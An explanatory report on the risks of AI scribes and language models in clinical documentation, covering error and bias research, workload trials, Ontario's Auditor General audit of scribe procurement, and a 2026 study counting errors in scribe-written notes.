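# Bias, misinformation and privacy risks of language models in medical writing, and the case for regulating them

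## How language models write medical text

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Since 2023, doctors, nurses, care workers and medical researchers have increasingly used language models to draft documents they used to type, dictate or leave to a human scribe. The models produce fluent drafts quickly, but some contain errors. Other people act on medical text, sometimes years later and when they can't ask the writer about it, so regulators and professional bodies are debating how much checking this software needs and who should do it.

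Medical writing includes several kinds of text. A clinical note is the record of a consultation, which later clinicians rely on. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a discharge summary as an outline of a hospital stay for the doctors who look after the patient afterwards. Care records are the running notes that care homes and social services keep on matters such as who has fallen and who needs help with washing. Letters go to patients, or between a family doctor and a specialist. Treatment guidelines draw on journal papers, so a false claim in a paper can affect more patients than one in a clinical note.

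Clinicians have reason to want help with paperwork. In outpatient practice, they spend about 27% of their time in direct contact with patients and 49% on desk work and the electronic health record (EHR), according to earlier research cited in *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026), a paper on a scribe that runs on the doctor's own device.

### One consultation, step by step

Most of the current argument concerns AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft the clinical note. In dictation, the doctor speaks sentences meant for the record, but a scribe has to turn a conversation into a note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that this extra step of interpretation can cause the scribe to omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or make them up.

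In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a painful knee, accompanied by her daughter. Halfway through the visit, the woman mentions that she stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets two weeks ago because they made her dizzy.

To record a visit with an AI scribe, the doctor asks the patient's permission, puts a phone on the desk and starts the app. Patients rarely refuse. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 22 patients declined in a Wisconsin trial and 99.92% agreed. But doctors don't always ask. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 63% of 141 British general practitioners (GPs) who used scribes in August 2025 said they routinely sought consent. Commercial scribes typically stream the audio to the cloud, which is the first point where data can leak. Encrypting the audio in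 transit doesn't remove the risk, because a company that processes speech on its own servers needs a readable copy. The device-based design in *MDwAIstScheduler* avoids this problem by keeping both the audio and the transcript off the network.

Speech recognition software converts the sound into a transcript and tries to label the speakers. It can attribute a daughter's complaint to her mother, or produce words during a silence. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) note in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* that clinicians have reported scribes confusing "did" with "did not" and working less well for people who don't speak English. So bias can enter before the language model writes anything, if some patients' speech is transcribed less accurately than others'.

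To draft a clinical note, the language model receives the transcript of the consultation and instructions about the format, then writes the note under the usual headings. Ten minutes of talk become half a page, so the model has to leave out most of what people said. If it leaves out a clinically relevant fact, such as the tablets a patient takes, the error is called an omission. The model can also make the opposite error, a hallucination, by adding a statement that nothing in the source supports. Notes about painful knees usually contain a line on the examination, so "no swelling, joint stable" is a likely continuation even if the doctor examined the knee in silence and the transcript contains nothing about it. Biased wording can also enter the note at this stage, because the model learned its phrasing from what people wrote about earlier patients.

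The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Some hospitals also require an attestation, which is a signed statement. In the emergency department that Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) studied in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the attestation states that the patient was notified and the draft was reviewed. All the earlier steps rely on this review to catch their errors, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens it. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, because the doctor has to remember what is missing, such as a patient's tablets, instead of spotting an error on the screen.

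The signed note enters the patient's electronic health record. The vendor's contract determines what happens to the audio and transcript, and some vendors' terms let them use or sell data derived from consultations after removing identifying details. Deleting the recording protects the patient's privacy but also destroys the only evidence anyone could later use to check the note.

After a note is written, a specialist reads it, a coder bills from it, and increasingly another language model summarises it. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) tested a tool at the University Medical Center Freiburg that drafts the conclusions of discharge letters from the patient's record alone, without audio. Its model was trained on 80,000 of the institution's own records. A tool of this kind can copy an error from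 the record into a new letter. If an earlier note wrongly lists an examination that was not in the visit transcript, checking the letter against the record will not reveal the mistake, because the record now contains it too.

### Misinformation, bias and personal health information

That last step is why hallucination and misinformation need separate words. Misinformation is false medical content passed on as true, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Suppose the scribe writes "non-smoker" when nobody mentioned smoking. This is a hallucination even if the woman has never smoked. If she does smoke, and an anaesthetist later plans her knee operation relying on the note, it has also become misinformation. Misinformation can also arise without hallucination, as when a model accurately summarises a letter containing a mistyped dose. Comparing a draft with its source catches hallucinations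 but not errors in the source itself.

Bias is a systematic difference in what is written about patients that their clinical facts do not justify. For example, two patients rate their back pain at eight out of ten, but one note reads "reports severe pain" and the other "claims severe pain but appears comfortable". One such pair might be chance, so finding bias takes many notes or a counterfactual test, in which researchers give a model the same record twice with one attribute changed, such as sex, and compare the outputs. Afshar and Baumann report stigmatising language in only 12 of 7,966 sampled notes. This low count is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether patients with the same facts get the same note. The trial's patients were also a poor group in which to look for such differences, because 88% were white and 98% preferred English.

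Personal health information is information about a person's health or care that can be linked to that person. A name beside a diagnosis qualifies. So does "head teacher of the village school, treated for depression in March", because many villagers could identify the teacher without a name. De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record can no longer readily be linked to a person, which may take more than deleting names.

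### How widely clinicians use the tools

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, found that 28% of the US doctors surveyed used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The share using it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes rose from 20% to 30%, and the share generating chart summaries rose from 12% to 28%. Patient privacy was the only item listed where more doctors expected AI to do harm than good. While 71% were concerned about tools from outside their institution, 42% were concerned about the institution's own. About a quarter had received no training in AI, and 92% wanted more.

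British estimates of how many GPs use AI scribes vary widely. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs and found that 40% currently used one, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a January 2026 survey of 1,004 GPs. In that survey, 52% used generative AI in clinical practice, and 41% of those used it for notes during the consultation, or about 21% of the whole sample. Five months earlier, on the same online platform, *Ambient AI in primary care* had put scribe users at 14%. Derksen's sample was younger and more male than the profession, but weighting the answers raised the estimate to 43%, so this doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps doctors who already use scribes are more likely to answer a survey about them. A fair estimate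 seems to be between a fifth and two fifths, with use rising quickly.

The GPs in Derksen and colleagues' sample named 34 different scribes. Of the current users, 63% had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation, and 26% had one that their practice had commissioned. Of those who described how they used it, 9% used it for help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses, which goes beyond transcription and note-writing. Among Blease and colleagues' respondents, the most used tool was ChatGPT, a general chatbot, at 67% of users.

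Large health systems buy AI scribes centrally and produce many notes with them. Afshar and Baumann report that 556 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin had generated 208,447 notes by January 2026, and that UW Health had cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35. In Europe, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* covers eighteen months at a single provider, Capio.

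### What the trials found on time and burnout

Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its rival Nabla, or work as usual. After two months, Nabla users had cut their time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% drop among DAX users was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which must have diluted the effect. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but the measured error rates come from other studies.

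In the Wisconsin trial, Afshar and Baumann randomised 66 practitioners into three waves. All were willing to use the scribe, which was made by Abridge, and the median practitioner used it for 71% of notes. The researchers removed a few extreme values that their own data processing had created. Without those values, time in notes fell by 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) per eight-hour day, but the reduction in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant.

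Observational studies suggest similar time savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a 2026 study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) had observers time 169 consultations in Singapore. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, although the consultations got no shorter, and doctors made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%.

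Oddly, burnout also fell among clinicians who saved little or no time. In the UCLA trial, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale among DAX users, who saved no time, and by 0.23 among Nabla users, where the interval just reached zero. A second UCLA trial, by Chin and colleagues, tested a tool for a later stage, summarising a patient's existing chart, on 284 clinicians over 90 days in early 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), the tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, and burnout scores still fell by 0.20 points. The clinicians opened or used only 14% of the summaries, and 57% raised concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations.

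One explanation is that drafting from a blank page tires people more than correcting a draft, even when both take equally long. Another is that doctors always know whether they have a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they wanted may answer a wellbeing survey more positively. The trials can't separate these explanations. Doctors' impressions are a poor guide to how much time they save. In a study of 252 physicians cited by *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), 86.5% believed that their documentation time had fallen, but this belief had no overall association with the measured change. The much-quoted drop in burnout from 51.9% to 38.8% in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* comes from comparing the same clinicians before and after 30 days of use. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health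 Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools the studies and rates the evidence on time saved as low in certainty. Its prediction intervals for burnout include the possibility of no effect.

So the benefit is probably real but fairly small, and that matters for safety. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, saving 16 minutes means saving less than a minute per note. That is what remained after whatever checking doctors did in these studies, and reading each draft more slowly and skeptically could use up the rest. The products also change while in use. Afshar and Baumann warn that a hospital has no control over a vendor's updates and gets no notice of them, so a scribe may behave differently in week 15 than it did in week 2.

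### The debate of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months doctors were proposing that it write discharge summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by physicians and by a language model for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers rated their overall quality about the same but found more omissions and inaccuracies in the model's summaries, according to *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, an article in the trade outlet Healthcare Innovation. In a small pilot at Stanford, errors were rare and physicians reported less burnout. They also overestimated the time saved. Nearly a third guessed more than 15 minutes per summary, while TechTarget puts the figure at 2.9 minutes.

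In July 2023, Meskó and Topol called for regulation in *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models* (2023). They listed clinical notes and discharge summaries among the coming uses and gave three main reasons for concern: models produce invented content in a very confident tone, can reproduce biases in their training data, and put patients' information at risk. At the time, Nuance, a Microsoft company, was adding GPT-4 to its note-taking software, and Nabla had built a documentation tool on GPT-3. UCLA later tested both companies' scribes.

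Meskó and Topol rejected the moratorium on stronger models that other technologists were demanding that spring. They wanted a new regulatory category for language models, guidance for hospitals that deploy them, and rules that would also cover sound and video. They also proposed that regulators oversee the companies, because approving each new version of a model separately would be unworkable. They based much of their case on what such models could do in principle, because hardly anyone had yet examined notes from real clinics. They also noted that a regulator has to act only if a developer claims a medical purpose for its model, or builds or adapts it for one, a condition that remains important in medical device law.

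## Ontario's approval of twenty AI scribes

AI scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices, according to a participant at a June 2026 meeting summarised in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). In Ontario, the closest thing to an official check on them has been a purchasing decision by Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency. The agency invited bids, scored them and put 20 vendors on an approved list, which took effect in April 2025. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit that Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, released on 12 May 2026 and that also covered chatbots and facial recognition.

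The Ministry of Health started the scribe programme and paid for part of it. Supply Ontario designed the bidding with the ministry, Ontario Health (the agency that coordinates the province's health services) and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. Nobody has to buy from the list of approved scribes, and a clinic can choose one that Supply Ontario has never reviewed, so the list works mainly as advice. OntarioMD told doctors that the list "removes the guesswork" in choosing a scribe.

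### Self-attestation, then 530 points

In the first stage, vendors attested that their products met requirements such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved on to the second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530. A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to be approved.

The written requirements were demanding. Supply Ontario's page about the list, *Tender-20123*, states that a scribe must tell speakers apart, handle diverse accents and warn the doctor if it fails to process part of a conversation. Vendors may not train their models on patients' information, even if it has been de-identified, with a narrow exception for adapting the product to the clinician who uses it.

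The table below gives the Auditor General's figures for the maximum score on each criterion and the average score among the 20 approved vendors. The last column is for an invented bidder. The SOC 2 Type 2 report listed in the table is an outside auditor's account of whether a company's security controls work as intended. Threat and privacy assessments check a system for weaknesses and for ways it could expose personal information.

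| Criterion | Maximum | Average of approved vendors | Invented bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 159 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 120 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 | 0 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Clinical format (templates, multiple speakers) | 47 | 43 | 47 |
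| Business (interface, training, price) | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** | **407** |

The invented bidder scores zero for accuracy, bias controls and all three security rows, and full marks for everything else. It loses 123 points and scores 407, which is 36 above the pass mark and 2 above the average of the vendors that Supply Ontario approved. The scoring rule would have passed such a company because no single criterion had a minimum score, although a real company with perfect privacy controls and no security is hard to imagine.

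A bidder with flawless notes and perfect security but no presence in Ontario could score at most 371 of the 530 points, because the questions on local presence were worth 159. Those questions covered local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and the location of the headquarters. Approval required 371 points, so the bidder would have to earn every other point. A province may have good reasons to buy from local firms, but those reasons are unrelated to whether a note names the right drug.

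The Auditor General concluded that security, accuracy and bias all carried too little weight. This is debatable for security, because the privacy and security rows, excluding bias controls, add up to 213 points, or 40% of the total. The criticism is much stronger for accuracy, which carried 4%, and for bias controls, which carried 2%. A vendor could earn more than twice as many points for accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes as for producing accurate notes.

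### The test with two recordings

All 20 points for accuracy depended on one exercise, in which Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their scribes and sent in the notes, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors. Scribes from 12 vendors recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and scribes from nine fabricated content. Some of the nine vendors' notes included therapy referrals or orders for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and others reported that the patient was anxious or that there were "no masses found". The last is a stock phrase from examination notes, like the "no swelling" in the invented knee consultation.

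Omissions were the most common error. Seventeen scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both. A chart in the audit shows only the six that did so in both, which makes omissions look like the rarest problem, and the C.D. Howe Institute repeats that figure as 30%.

These figures count vendors rather than errors, so a scribe that made one error counts the same as one that made ten. The Auditor General did not report how many errors each note contained or how a doctor's own notes of the same recordings would have compared. Because all the scribes processed the same audio, a single indistinct drug name could account for all 12 drug errors. That would make the result less general, though drug names are often hard to make out in real consultations too.

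The test may also have made the products look better than they were. Vendors generated the notes offline, with no evaluator watching, and signed an attestation that they had not edited them. The Auditor General noted that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result, although she did not report that any had. Because a language model usually writes a slightly different note on each run, a vendor could have run a recording five times, submitted the best note and still truthfully attested that nobody had edited it.

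### Missing reports and untested claims

Supply Ontario asked bidders to submit security documents or give a date by which they could. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no SOC report and neither of the two security certificates the agency also accepted. Five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. All 20 declared that they had the necessary documents.

When a SOC 2 report did arrive, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether the outside auditor had noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks specific to AI. They also took the vendors' word that patients' data stayed in Canada. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool sent patients' details from a meeting at an Ontario hospital to current and former staff.

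Supply Ontario states that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification, and OntarioMD described the process as "verifying" that vendors follow best practices in cybersecurity. Bidders were allowed to offer a date instead of a certificate, so Supply Ontario may have meant that vendors could provide it later. But a family doctor choosing from the list would reasonably have assumed from these official statements that somebody had already seen one.

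Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. The approved vendors averaged 6 out of 10 for these descriptions. The Auditor General gave misheard accents as an example of how bias can arise. Supply Ontario was already using simulated consultations, so it could have run a simple, inexpensive counterfactual test for this by having people with different accents record the same script and then comparing the notes.

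The same audit describes a similar lapse outside medicine. Ontario plans to use facial recognition to verify people's identities online, and the responsible ministry did not challenge a vendor's test on 214 people, even though the vendor described the sample as too small in its own report.

Doctors were the last safeguard. OntarioMD's guidelines told them to review every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. England, which the Auditor General used as a comparison, has told its health service to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

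### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

Five of the audit's ten recommendations were for Supply Ontario, and the agency rejected half of one. In that half, the Auditor General asked it to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy in future purchases of AI systems. Supply Ontario replied that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these factors appropriate weight.

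That would be a good answer if the agency had verified the mandatory requirements, because a requirement that excludes any vendor that fails it matters more than any number of points. But in the first stage vendors only had to state that they met the requirements, so a careless or dishonest vendor could pass as easily as a good one.

Supply Ontario accepted the other half of the recommendation, to set minimum scores, which would probably achieve more. Suppose the agency had doubled the points for accuracy to 40 and kept the pass mark at 70%. A bidder with zero for accuracy and full marks elsewhere would still have scored 510 points, well above the pass mark of 385. A minimum score for accuracy would have excluded that bidder whatever the weights. Unfortunately, Supply Ontario's written response ties the new minimums to security and privacy and does not mention accuracy or bias.

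The agency agreed to the other four recommendations, some more firmly than others:

- **Security reports.** It has written an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report into all current scribe contracts. For future software purchases it will "assess" making such reports mandatory where feasible.
- **Bias.** It will require vendors to provide bias test results in future AI purchases. The results will still come from the vendors, although the recommendation also allowed the agency to run its own tests.
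- **Live demonstrations.** It will "consider" them.
- **Sign-off by doctors.** It will work with vendors to find out whether future scribes could make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note.

A compulsory sign-off would at least establish who was responsible for a note. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because a hurried doctor can tick a box without reading the draft, and automation bias affects doctors who do read it.

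Most of these changes will not affect the products that doctors use now. The current arrangement runs until 27 April 2028, with an option to extend it by a year. Supply Ontario now lists 29 vendors, and the recommendations do not include repeating the accuracy test on scribes already on the list.

### The replies to the audit

Several people who use or study scribes objected that the test was out of date. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated. He praised the programme as a rare case of government leadership and blamed "ill-informed accountants" for the attacks on it. Henry Li, an Edmonton emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, also dated the tests to 2024 and said models had become much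 more accurate since (Glauser, *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, 2026).

The audit gives no date for the test. The C.D. Howe Institute says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, but the test must have come before the list took effect that April, so the critics are probably right or nearly right about the date. They also have a strong point about error rates, because language models have improved a great deal since then and the figure of 12 in 20 is a poor guide to how often a scribe gets a drug wrong in December 2026.

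This objection doesn't answer the criticism of the purchasing process. Supply Ontario's evaluators noted the errors before the agency approved the vendors, and its scoring rule could have let much worse notes pass. If scribes change so fast that a 2024 test is no longer informative, that test is a weak basis for a three-year approval. Newer versions are likely to be better, but the agency has announced no test to check this.

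Doctors also complained that the Auditor General had ignored their role in reviewing notes. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that doctors are responsible for correcting a scribe's note just as they would correct a medical student's. The test measured drafts, and patients' records should contain fewer errors than those drafts did. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician interviewed for the same article, caught his scribe recording a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as not drinking at all. Haque considers the tool highly accurate, and his corrections are evidence that review works. But a doctor can only report the errors he noticed, and neither the critics nor the Auditor General measured how many remain after review.

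Haque's examples also weaken the government's first response. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the hallucinations had arisen only while the province was reviewing the scribes and "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. He was right that the evaluators had found the errors during the review, but the province then approved the products that had made them. Spence replied that scribes were already in use, including by her own doctor, whom she had asked to check the transcript of her visit.

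Crawford added that doctors with scribes were saving an average of five to seven hours a week. That is about three to four times the saving in the Wisconsin trial, which comes to less than two hours over a five-day week.

A spokesperson for the health minister replied that about 5,000 physicians in Ontario were using a scribe and that there were no known reports of harm to patients, according to Giancola and Vescera in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news*. This is somewhat reassuring, because a scribe that often caused obvious injuries would presumably have attracted complaints. But less visible harm could go unreported. If a note leaves out a patient's depression and the next doctor therefore doesn't ask about it, the ministry would find out only if somebody noticed the gap, traced it to the scribe and reported it. Supply Ontario's privacy requirements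 make such tracing harder, because the scribe should delete its copy of the note once the doctor has put it in the patient's record.

The spokesperson also said that use of scribes was voluntary and required the patient's consent. One participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting mentioned a physician who had declined to see a patient because the patient didn't want a scribe used.

In June 2026 Giancola and Vescera reported a further problem with the vetting. The website of ADGScribe, one of the approved products, carried testimonials from two doctors whom the reporters could not find in the register of any Canadian province. The same headshots appeared elsewhere online with different names and occupations. The company did not respond to their questions. If the testimonials are fake, that would be a reason not to rely on a vendor's own statements, though it would not show whether the product's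 notes are good. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, called for the province to restart the procurement and make every vendor apply again.

### Procurement as a form of regulation

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff are family doctors who use AI scribes and research health technology. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the most significant finding was the agency's reliance on what vendors reported about themselves, and that press coverage of hallucinations missed this point. They want independent verification in place before Supply Ontario buys its next big system, a single province-wide electronic record for primary care.

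A public buyer can do much of what a regulator does by setting conditions, demanding evidence and writing both into a contract. It doesn't have to wait for a new law, and its power doesn't depend on whether a vendor claims a medical purpose for its product. Meskó and Topol identified that dependence as a limit on regulators. Supply Ontario used this power when it restricted the use of patients' data for training, and again when it added annual security reports to its contracts.

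The Ontario case shows two weaknesses in this approach. A buyer has goals besides safety, and here support for local companies counted for more than accuracy, bias controls and the three security rows combined. An optional list also binds only the vendors on it. Falk warned that without formal governance, clinicians would go back to unmanaged consumer tools. The Auditor General's figures for the civil service suggest that approving a tool may not prevent this either. Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website approved for Ontario's public servants, but it accounted for 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025.

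Stricter checks need not put clinicians off. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, later ran its own scribe programme, which drew on Ontario's work. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, Infoway's outside advisers took part in testing the vendors and in live demonstrations, the step that Supply Ontario had left out. More than 10,000 providers registered within two weeks, though the year of funded licences must explain much of the demand.

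No published follow-up yet shows whether Supply Ontario has kept its promises. The Auditor General's annual report of 1 December 2026 is more than 500 pages long, and the highlights in *Ontario’s auditor general has released her latest report. Here are the highlights* (Freeman, 2026) concern subways, animal welfare, government advertising and vaccination. In early December, the Auditor General's website listed no follow-up to the AI audit among its latest releases. The office normally follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five, so its first check is due in 2028. The current scribe arrangement expires that year unless Supply Ontario extends it.

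## Counting the errors in notes by three AI scribes

Ontario's test of AI scribes used two recordings and probably dates from 2024. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) published a much larger count, *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. In 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%), they found at least one error that survived a deliberately hostile review. They also measured the effect of their counting rules on this figure and found that it was large.

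### How the census worked

No real patients took part. Fifty-seven of the consultations came from PriMock57, a public set of recordings in which British clinicians talk to actors. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C processed audio of the consultations. Scribe A received written transcripts and produced two notes for each, in different formats. Fox and colleagues don't name the products.

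Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors 12 times. In 11 of these passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, including many duplicates and trivial ones. The same model rated 5,898 of them as important enough to go on to the next stage.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tried to refute these candidates. Each read the whole note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if it could defend doing so, for example because the note contained a fair paraphrase, a justified clinical inference or a discrepancy too small to matter. When the two disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. The first two models agreed to keep 423 candidates, and GPT-5.4 kept 195 of the 812 on which they disagreed, leaving 618 verified findings.

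There were fewer than 618 separate errors, because several passes could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265, although a cruder way of merging duplicates gave between 352 and 529. Duplicates don't affect the 31.3% figure, because each note counts once, no matter how many findings it contains.

Two clinicians then checked samples of the candidates without knowing which ones the models had kept. Fox, the lead author and a physician, accepted 20 of 21 verified findings, and Hannah Warren-Miell, a doctor with no other role in the study, accepted all 12 of hers. So false alarms are probably uncommon among the 618, although 33 is a small sample.

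The samples also contained 13 candidate errors that the models had rated as highly important but rejected, and the two doctors judged all 13 to be real. The models may have rejected many real errors, or doctors may tend to agree when shown a suspected error. Between them, the two doctors accepted 45 of 46 items. The researchers didn't include any deliberately false items, so the check can't show how readily the doctors would have accepted one.

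### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines, with 111 findings from about 47 distinct errors. Some notes left out the patient's answer about allergies even though the doctor was prescribing a drug. Others recorded the wrong drug or dose. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another patient took ibuprofen for period pain, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Cetraben, a skin cream, was recorded as cetirizine, an antihistamine.

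Perhaps the most dangerous error came from a consultation about chest pain. The patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is an emergency treatment for heart attacks, so a doctor who trusted this note might withhold it.

Scribes also invented names and sexes, which accounted for 93 findings from about 49 errors. One note described a patient who had introduced himself as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". When another patient's name was inaudible, the note used "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the patient's record would already have the name and sex, so these errors should be rarer in a clinic. But the scribes filled in missing information with specific details instead of flagging that it was missing, and the aspirin allergy shows what can happen when the record doesn't have the information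 either.

On telephone calls, Scribes B and C recorded physical examinations that could not have happened. During one call, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Such errors can be hard to spot because the details may be true even though no clinician observed them. A later doctor will usually give more weight to a colleague's examination than to a patient's description over the phone. Fox and colleagues found about 13 such errors in 10 consultations, but they give no rate because they don't know how many of the 142 consultations took place by telephone.

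Several notes recorded plans as already carried out. An electrocardiogram that the patient still had to book appeared as done, and a choice between two antibiotics appeared as two prescriptions. In another consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given.

Scribe A often left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud. One of its notes included the advice for gastroenteritis but never mentioned the condition. The other two scribes made no errors of this kind, which suggests a fault in the design of Scribe A's notes rather than a general weakness of language models.

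A model graded the 617 findings and rated 476 as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. This proportion is high partly because earlier stages had already removed most minor errors.

The share of notes with at least one finding was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. These figures don't rank the products fairly, because Scribe A worked from transcripts and so could not make speech recognition errors, which may well be the source of mistakes like Cetraben for cetirizine. They do show that the overall rate was not due to a single bad product.

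### A strict standard and a lenient one

To find out how much the instruction to refute mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes and their 1,295 candidates again, with only the instruction changed. The strict version had told the model to reject a candidate whenever it was uncertain. The lenient version asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

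| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict (the census method) | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

In this experiment, one review found errors in 28% of the notes and another found errors in 97% of the same notes. A hospital comparing scribes by error rates from different reviews could therefore prefer one whose notes are no better. Even with the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study with a similar result, in which the rate of flagged errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

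None of these figures is the true error rate, because there is no neutral way to decide how small a mistake can be and still count. The strict figure is best read as a minimum. The lenient one includes matters of style and placement that few patients would care about. For example, the model upheld 88.5% of complaints about text under the wrong heading with the lenient instruction, and 4.3% with the census method.

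The strict standard also changes which errors appear common. In the full census, the models upheld 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about invented content, but only 6.1% of omissions. A reviewer can check a disputed dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a patient's job is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer told to reject anything arguable will usually reject it. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might not look.

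So the low share of omissions among the verified findings (23.1%) isn't good evidence that scribes rarely omit things. Omissions were the most common error in Ontario's test and made up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own.

Language models may also be poor at noticing omissions. In a companion paper, the same team tested models on notes with known errors, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. They did somewhat better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones.

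### Limits of the census

Real consultations are longer and messier than the ones in this study. The error rate was 43.4% for PriMock57, 28.3% for the American visits, and 18.3% and 13.5% for the two sets that the researchers wrote, so the overall error rate depended on the mix of recordings. The planted details didn't inflate it, because the researchers' own scenarios had the lowest rates.

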